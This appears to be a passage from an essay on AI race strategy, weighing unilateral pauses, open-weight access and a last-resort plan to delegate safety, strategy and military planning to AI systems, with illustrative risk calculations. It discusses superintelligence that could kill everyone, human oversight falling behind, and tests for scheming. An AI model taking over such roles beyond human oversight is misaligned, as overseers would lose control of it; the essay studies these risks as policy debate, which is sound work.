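According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin also warned that Plan C could create mistrust among the safety-focused companies, which have to agree on a joint pause. He would prefer stronger defences for everyone, split model weights and wider access to open-weight AI. Wider access shortens the leader's lead and adds competitors, but it might greatly reduce enmity, because losing the race would matter less if the losers could still use the technology.

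*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander agrees that a mutual pause should come first and accepts that the careful companies might fail to arrange one, but he denies that the better side should then surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

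Pace answers with a different comparison, and asks us to imagine that Mexican drug cartels are building an army to overthrow the government. A group of citizens responds by building its own army, planning to seize power first and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

Pace's militia is the closer comparison in one respect, because a careful company's superintelligence could kill everyone even if every rival dropped out, whereas Ukraine's army protects Ukrainians whether or not Russia attacks again. But Pace's comparison includes a government that can arrest both groups, and Plan C is meant for a world in which no government will intervene. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest for a company that is much more careful than its rivals and has already tried everything else. It is a weak reason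 to race while governments are still discussing limits.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander criticises too simple a version of a unilateral pause, since a company could pause and then resume if nobody joined it. He adds that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence that depends on guessing what others will do. Plan C would require its leaders to act on such evidence, because they would have to use uncertain reports about a secretive rival to judge the last moment to release their AI. They could release it too early and lose time for safety work, or wait too long and let the careless rival win.

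Recent behaviour by AI developers doesn't fully support either view. Axios reported that the breach of Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its model training. Altman later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has published a second essay on pacing the frontier, which lists what legislation should include and steps that Anthropic has already taken alone. Both companies are still racing, but they have shown that a leading developer can slow some of its work without waiting for others to do the same.

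### Whether preparing for a last resort makes it likelier

Discussing emergency delegation in public could help bring it about. Similarly, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* suggests that popularising the idea of an arms race might be unwise because it could accelerate one.

The trust dilemma shows one way this could happen. Suppose a government learns of a plan for emergency deference and finds it convincing. It now thinks a rushed project has a better chance of producing safe superintelligence, so the value it places on racing alone rises from 8 to 9.5. This doubles the confidence it needs in its rival, from 33 to 67 percent. A treaty that was good enough before may now fail, even if nobody has deferred to AI.

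Having delegation as a fallback could also weaken efforts to avoid needing it. Executives who believe that AI can take over the safety work at the end have less reason to pay for human oversight now, and as oversight falls behind, deferring to AI looks more necessary. Rivals who hear of the preparations may begin their own.

Staying silent about delegation also has risks. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which discusses the July statement by AI company staff, argues that without groundwork, developers will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. The same reasoning applies to delegation. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to gradually come to defer to AI systems whether or not they plan to, and an unprepared company would choose its tests, overseers and limits during a crisis.

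A rough calculation with invented numbers can compare the two dangers. Suppose that without preparation there is a 30 percent chance that someone defers to AI systems, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent if they do and 20 percent if they don't. The total risk is then 32 percent. If preparation cut the risk of catastrophe from deferring to 40 percent, it would lower the total risk as long as the chance of deferring stayed below 60 percent, double the original figure. If it cut that risk only to 55 percent, the chance of deferring would have to stay below about 34 percent.

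A company might also calm the race by promising not to defer first, much as China says it will not be the first to use nuclear weapons. In a trust dilemma, both sides would want to keep such a promise if they believed each other. But Katzke and Futerman consider public statements a weak form of commitment, and doubt that any realistic promise could bind a state that thought its survival was at stake. A company's promise would be even weaker as long as nobody outside the company could check it.

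Some preparations are much less provocative than others. Tests for scheming and records of how well AI predicts the results of safety research would be just as useful to inspectors enforcing a pause as to anyone preparing to delegate. But a rival who discovered thousands of AI copies waiting with signed authorization to take over strategy and military planning would have good reason to think their owner meant to use them.
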